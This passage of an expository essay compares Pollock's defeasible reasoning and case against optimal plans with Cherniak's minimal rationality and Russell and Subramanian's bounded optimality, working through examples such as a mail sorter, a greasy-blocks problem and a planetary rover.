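The two can differ because most reasoning is defeasible. If an object looks red, that is a good reason to believe it is red, but further considerations can defeat this reason. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, such as a reliable witness who says the object is blue. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the original reason supports the conclusion. If the light is red, the object's appearance no longer shows much about its colour, but the red light is not evidence that the object isn't red.

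Suppose a robot sees a cup that looks red and concludes that the cup is red. The robot also knows that it is in a photographer's darkroom and that darkrooms have red lamps, but it has not yet connected these facts with the cup. Once it connects them, its belief about the cup is no longer justified. Later it works out, from a maintenance record already in its memory, that someone replaced the red lamp with a white one that morning, and the belief is justified again. The robot received no new information after seeing the cup.

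If no further reasoning would overturn the belief, it was warranted all along, even while it was unjustified. An agent can therefore move away from the ideal by reasoning more, at least for a while. A robot that had to act after its first step of reasoning would have done better than one that had to act after its second, and neither robot could have known this in advance.

### How OSCAR reasons without finishing

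A program that makes only deductive inferences can stop when it finds a proof, because further reasoning from the same premises cannot overturn it. OSCAR, Pollock's artificial agent, cannot treat its defeasible conclusions as settled, since any of them might have a defeater that it has not found. By Church's theorem, no algorithm can always establish that a defeater does not follow from what the agent knows. OSCAR therefore has to act on what is justified so far and be ready to revise its conclusions.

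It limits the work by reasoning in two directions, forwards from what it perceives and believes, and backwards from the questions it wants to answer. This serves the same purpose as Cherniak's requirement that inferences be apparently useful. According to Hitchcock, OSCAR also records which conclusions rest on which reasons and which arguments attack which others. It then looks for consistent ways of marking the steps "defeated" or "undefeated":

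1. A step is undefeated if nothing attacks it or any earlier step on which it depends.
2. A step is also undefeated if the steps it rests on are undefeated and everything that attacks it is defeated.
3. A step is defeated if it rests on a defeated step or if something undefeated attacks it.

Sometimes more than one marking obeys these rules. In Pollock's example, Jones and Smith are equally trusted, but Jones says that it is raining and Smith says that it is not. One marking accepts Jones's report and rejects Smith's, and another does the reverse. OSCAR accepts a conclusion only if it is undefeated in every such marking, so it believes neither report. Pollock does not extend this caution to action. He thinks a donkey midway between two equally good bales of hay should pick one at random instead of starving.

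In OSCAR, a conclusion is as strong as the weakest premise or inference behind it. Pollock thinks that multiplying probabilities instead would make it impossible to justify building bridges. If an engineer designs a girder from 100 independent pieces of information, each 99 per cent certain, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37 per cent. Pollock's rule is easy to compute, but it ignores how small risks accumulate. Hitchcock, who generally agrees with Pollock here, notes that Pollock does not answer the standard argument that degrees of confidence must obey the laws of probability.

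Some decisions must be made too quickly for reasoning. A robot that reasoned about whether to take its hand off a hot stove would burn the hand before reaching a decision. Pollock therefore gives his agents quick, inflexible routines for such cases, which slower reasoning can override when there is time.

### What a designer gets from each

Cherniak gives the designer minimum conditions that a robot must meet to have beliefs. Suppose a robot stores the sentences "the battery is low" and "a low battery will stop me", but neither these nor any other stored sentences ever affect what it does. Under his conditions, the sentences are not beliefs, even if the programmer calls them that. A robot that meets the conditions may still reason poorly, and they do not determine which inference it should make next. Pollock's rules also specify which conclusions to accept at each stage and when to withdraw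 them.

Cherniak also gives a reason for not removing every imperfection. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so one bad belief could in principle corrupt the rest. An agent that makes only some inferences and keeps its beliefs in partly separate compartments is less exposed to this risk. Cherniak compares this to fault-tolerant software, in which errors stay where they arise.

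He was much less hopeful about testing a complete mind. He estimated that a person's knowledge, memories, goals and skills come to about three million items, most of them memories of particular events. He cited studies in which properly tested software still had about one bug in every 100 statements. He also considered a mind of ten million items with 100 statements each, which at that rate would contain ten million bugs.

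Proof seemed impractical, because the programs people had proved correct were at most a few hundred lines long. Engineers have since verified much longer ones, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, which has nearly 9,000 lines. But Cherniak also argued that reasoning fast enough to be useful will sometimes be wrong, so a tester has to decide which errors are acceptable and which situations matter most. In his view, those decisions depend on human purposes that nobody knows how to specify completely.

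This is awkward for Pollock, who tested his theories by building them. He reported that his theories almost always failed the first time he ran them, and that he had changed or abandoned some as a result. Cherniak's argument does not undermine this method for parts small enough to examine separately, and OSCAR's defeasible reasoner may be one. But Pollock wanted to build an entire artificial person, and he warned that systems that work on toy problems often fail on realistic ones. If Cherniak is right, running the complete system could reveal many mistakes without ever giving its designer good reason to think that few remained.

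## Russell's bounded optimality and Pollock's case against optimal plans

Even if nobody can test a complete mind thoroughly, a designer still needs a way to rank complete agents. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian propose judging agents by their programs, because programs are what designers control.

### The best program for a given machine

An agent, on their account, consists of a machine M and a program l that M runs. At each moment the machine takes in what the agent perceives, executes a limited number of instructions and produces an action, which may be to do nothing while the program is still computing. The designer specifies a class of environments **E**, a probability p(E) for each environment in it, and a utility U for each possible history of events. The value of a program is then the expected utility of the history it produces:

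V(l, M, **E**) = Σ p(E) · U(history produced by l on M in E)

A bounded-optimal agent runs a program whose value is at least as high as that of any other program M can run:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), taken over all programs l that run on M

A perfectly rational agent would have to do as well as any conceivable way of responding to what it perceives, even if no program on M could compute the responses in time. A chess program that searched every line to the end would find the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long and would lose on the clock. The new definition compares a program only with others that M can run. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^67,108,864 programs. Most of them do not play legal chess, but because their number is finite, at least one has the best expected results against a given population of opponents.

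Russell and Subramanian credit the term "bounded optimality" to the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, who used it in 1987. On his web page *Bounded optimality*, Horvitz says the designer must consider the whole sequence of problems an agent will meet, perhaps over its lifetime. He contrasts this goal with the heuristic approaches of Simon and James March. Russell and Subramanian similarly complain that satisficing theorists could calculate the best aspiration level for some problems but took the rest of the agent's design as given.

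### From metareasoning to whole programs

Russell had earlier worked on metareasoning, which is reasoning about which computations to do and when to stop and act. According to the abstract of a grant that supported him, available on Grantome, the approach was to treat computations as actions and use decision theory to choose between them. Suppose that further search would lose 2 units of value through delay and has a 0.5 chance of finding an option worth 3 units more than the present one. The expected gain is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is less than 2, so the agent should stop searching and act. If the delay lost only 1 unit, the agent should continue.

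But this calculation also takes time. If that time reduces the payoff by 1, an agent that does the calculation and then stops loses 1, while an agent that searches without doing it first loses only 0.5 on average. Russell and Subramanian point out that finding the best computation for each decision is often harder than the decision itself. An ideal of perfect metareasoning therefore makes the same mistake as the classical rule, ignoring the computation needed to meet it. They optimize the program instead, because one program generates all the deliberations in an agent's life. The best program may include some metareasoning, such as a quick rule for how far ahead to look in chess, or none at all.

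Under Pollock's principle, the expected value of a master plan reflects what the agent gives up to carry it out, but not the time the agent spent finding it. The section title "Higher-Order Decisions" in *Thinking about Acting* is no evidence that he counted planning time, because the section belongs to the chapter on actions that an agent may be unable to perform, which comes before the chapters on plans. In the abstract of a paper on irrationality, Pollock does say that people can reason about their own thinking and redirect parts of it, and that it can be rational for them to break the usual rules of reasoning when they do. This leaves room for metareasoning but does not provide a rule for when to stop thinking.

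### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian wanted to show that designers could build provably bounded-optimal agents, so they chose the simple case of a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It must sort or reject each letter by the time the next one arrives, and that time is not known in advance. It can run several recognition procedures in turn, each with a known running time and accuracy. When time runs out, it acts on the answer from the most accurate procedure it has completed.

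If the machine knew the deadline, the best program would run only the most accurate procedure that could finish in time. If there were no deadline but each second carried a fixed penalty, the best program would again run a single procedure, the one with the highest accuracy after subtracting the penalty for its running time. When the deadline is uncertain, running several procedures in sequence can do better. Suppose, with invented figures, that a quick procedure takes 1 second and is right 40 per cent of the time, and a slow one takes 6 seconds and is right 90 per cent of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and an unread letter is worth nothing.

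| Program | Expected share of letters sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Quick procedure only | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 |
| Slow procedure only | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.51 |

In the last row, the quick answer is the best available from second 1 to second 7, and the slow answer from then on.

Russell and Subramanian give algorithms that find the best sequence, and they tested them on a simulated mail sorter with 40 neural networks to choose from. The best sequence and the best single network both reached their peak performance at about six letters a minute. At that rate the sequence did about 7 per cent better on the same machine, and it handled more variable arrival times better. The 7 per cent figure depends on an assumed formula relating a network's running time to its accuracy, so it does not predict the gain in a real sorting office. The proof that the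 sequence is the best available does not depend on that formula.

The designer does not need to know the accuracies in advance. Suppose a learning algorithm produces procedures within 0.02 of the best possible accuracy and estimates their accuracy to within 0.01. Then, with high probability, the finished program's value is within 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04 of the best.

### Asymptotic bounded optimality

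Exact optimality on one machine is a fragile property, since a small change in the hardware can change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard. A program l is asymptotically bounded optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that

V*(l, kM, n, **E**) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, **E**) for every program l′ and every n > n₀

Here n is an environment's complexity, V* is a program's lowest value in any environment of that complexity, and kM is a version of M that is k times faster or has k times more memory. A program that meets this standard will, on a machine better than M by a fixed factor, at least match the worst-case value of every rival on M once environments are complex enough.

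This slack makes it possible to write one program for all deadlines. The program runs, in turn, the best procedures for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on. Suppose a program designed for the actual deadline has an answer after 5 seconds. The procedure for 8 seconds gives an answer at least as good, and the general program completes it after 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds, or 3.75 seconds on a machine four times as fast. So with k = 4, the general program always has an answer at least as good by the deadline. If an answer steadily loses value with time instead of having a deadline, the designer has to add Simon's device, an aspiration level, to Russell's kind of program so that it stops when an answer is good enough.

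### Does Pollock's argument apply to programs?

Pollock's *Against Optimality* does not mention Russell or Horvitz in its text or references, and the opening chapter of his *Rational Cognition* does not mention Russell. Readers of these works have to apply his argument to bounded optimality themselves.

Pollock (2003) argues in the abstract of *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents* that nobody can define optimality for plans, and that even if somebody could, it would be unreasonable to require agents to find optimal ones.

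The first step does not carry over to programs. It depended on an agent nearly always being able to extend a local plan, for example by adding "then recharge" to "go to office 2". A program for the office robot's whole working life already determines what the robot will do about its battery. Changing that behaviour produces a different program, which was already among the finitely many that the machine can run. Programs are like universal plans in this respect, and Pollock allowed that comparing universal plans by expected value makes sense. Unlike a universal plan, though, a program does not have to list every situation. It can be short, and can make and revise local plans as it runs.

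Locally global planning might even be the bounded-optimal program for some rover. Pollock comes close to this idea when he says that the best planning algorithms for an agent may depend on its circumstances and cognitive limits, so there may be no single algorithm that is best for every agent.

Pollock's second step does not apply to the agent either. The designer searches for the best program, so a mail sorter can run it without searching for it or knowing that it is the best.

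### Where Pollock accepts optimizing

Pollock accepts that some problems have optimal solutions, such as his greasy-blocks problem. There are 300 blocks on a table, each with its own button. Pushing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove the block. Each block removed earns $100. Half the blocks, on average, are greasy. The arm always removes a clean block but succeeds with a greasy one only 10 per cent of the time. The agent has 300 chances to push a button, and between pushes it can pay $1 to see which blocks remain, though not which are greasy. People solve this problem at once, but the planners Pollock surveyed could not.

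The optimal plan is to push each button once and never look. A first push succeeds with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so it is worth $55 − $2 = $53. A block still there after a push must be greasy, so a second push is worth only $10 − $2 = $8. The agent should therefore use every chance on a new block, and looking would not change what it does. The plan is worth $15,900.

Pollock calculates that a planner working through the agent's possible states of knowledge would face more than 10^744 of them. But the example also supports Russell, because the best policy fits into one line of code. The number of states therefore doesn't prove that a designer cannot find the best program.

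Pollock also says when optimizing is "both well-defined and desirable". The problem must be fixed from the start. In addition, either plans for different goals must not interact, or the agent must have few actions and situations to consider over a short period. He thinks a designer might build a successful mail-delivery robot this way. Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter qualifies, since the task is fixed and each letter is a separate problem drawn at random from the same distribution. Their proofs therefore concern a case in which Pollock had no objection to optimizing.

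### An agent with no fixed domain

Pollock's challenge concerns agents like the planetary rover, for which, he says, "The only planning domain is the whole world." Bounded optimality requires a class of environments and a probability for each, and it is unclear where a rover's designer would get these.

One answer is that the designer can include unknown planets in the class. Suppose, again with invented figures, that program A ignores the colour of the sand and is worth 10 on a planet with firm ground but 2 on one with loose sand. Program B stops to test each new kind of sand and is worth 8 on firm ground and 7 on loose. If the designer gives firm ground a probability of 0.8, A is better, with an expected value of 8.4 to B's 7.8. At 0.5, B is better, by 7.5 to 6. So there can be a best program even for an agent facing an unfamiliar world, and it may well be one that learns.

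The ranking changes, however, when the probability of firm ground passes about 0.71, and the designer may have no good reason to put the probability above or below that figure. In the abstract of a paper written for a NASA workshop, Pollock denies that a rover can be assumed to have a complete set of probabilities, and its designer is in little better position. So his challenge shows that two competent designers may disagree about which program is best and have no evidence to settle the matter. It does not show that there is no best program for an agent at large.

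Russell and Subramanian acknowledge part of this difficulty. Their results on learning assume that the environment keeps producing the same kind of problem. They consider this assumption too restrictive, partly because what an agent learns may affect which problems it meets next.

### Judging the design as a whole

In his account of what makes a design rational, Pollock distinguishes human rationality, the reasoning norms people happen to have, from generic rationality, which belongs to any agent that solves the same design problem. Human reasoning is one solution, produced by evolution. People apparently have no built-in rule for getting from "if it rained, the grass is wet" and "the grass is not wet" to "it did not rain", and have to learn this step. An artificial agent with the rule built in would not be irrational just because it differed from people.

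Pollock also thinks that a designer should evaluate the whole cognitive architecture and value true beliefs only as far as they help the agent act. Someone crossing a lawn needs the rough rule that people who walk over tricycles tend to fall, not a calculation in quantum mechanics. This is close to Russell's view, but Pollock does not assume that a design problem has a single best solution. He also does not fix one goal, such as survival, for all agents, since the designer of a kamikaze robot does not want it to survive. He looks for features, such as defeasible reasoning and long-range planning, that would serve many goals.

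The two views also differ about what goes on inside the agent. Pollock's rational agents choose actions using their beliefs and likings. Russell and Subramanian judge an agent only by its results, so a neural network that sorts mail can be bounded optimal without having anything like a belief.

Some psychologists apply an idea like Russell's to people. In resource-rational analysis, they assume that human mental strategies make nearly the best use of limited time and memory, and derive predictions from this. Pollock's view gives a reason for caution about that assumption, because he thinks some features of human reasoning may be arbitrary design choices.

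Pollock also needs to defend his theory of planning as a whole, and the philosopher Adam Morton, reviewing *Thinking about Acting*, finds that he does not. Pollock argues at each stage that his procedures make good use of limited resources. Together, they produce an agent that calculates carefully about small plans and follows a loose outline for its life that it seldom examines. Morton objects that efficient parts need not make an efficient whole, and that Pollock has not shown this division of effort to be better than others. For example, a rover with ten minutes before a storm could have an excellent route planner and an excellent weather forecaster and still fail because it gave nine minutes to the wrong one.

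Russell and Subramanian treat this division of time as the main problem in combining programs. They report that a designer can solve it efficiently when the parts form a tree with limited branching. Pollock's planner alternates between planning and finding out about the world, so its parts may not form such a tree.

Morton also suspects that procedures designed to save computation may be harder to follow without slips. Bounded optimality accounts for this automatically, because a program's value depends on what it actually does on the machine.

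### Can anyone find the best program?

Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be difficult to achieve for all but very simple agents. It can be hard even for the mail sorter, and they cite a result by John Binder about algorithms that can learn about the deadline only by querying its probability at individual times. In the worst case, any such algorithm needs an exponential number of queries to find the best sequence. Approximate methods are much faster and find sequences that are nearly as good.

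The asymptotic standard is one response to this difficulty, but it helps only if k is small. A program that needs a machine a million times faster to match other programs could meet the definition and still be useless on the designer's machine.

A better reply is that designers can use the measure V without finding the maximum. They can estimate the values of two programs by running both in sample environments, keep the better one, and compare again when somebody writes a third. Designers who do this apply Pollock's rule to programs, as his agents apply it to plans. Designers also have limited time, so the second step of his argument applies to them, and it would be unreasonable to demand that they find the best program. Russell and Subramanian expect research to focus more on how designs converge towards the optimum than on the optimum itself. They also describe an agent that learns but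 whose program is too small to settle into a stable best form. Such an agent will have to keep rewriting itself as it becomes obsolete, which resembles Pollock's endless planning loop.

A designer who has to decide how long to look for a better program also seems to face a regress, because that decision is itself a metareasoning problem, and the designer must then decide how long to spend on it. The agent avoids the regress because it just runs its program, much as Pollock's reasoners follow their norms without looking them up. The regress doesn't affect the definition of bounded optimality either, since whether a program is bounded optimal depends on how it performs, not on whether its designer spent the right amount of time finding it.

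The designer must still decide when to stop analyzing, but one analysis can serve many decisions. If a machine sorts a million letters, an analysis that uses 1,000 units of resources adds only 0.001 units per letter. A machine that repeated the analysis for each letter would use the full 1,000 units every time. A rover that keeps meeting new kinds of problem would save much less, because less of the designer's analysis would apply to them.
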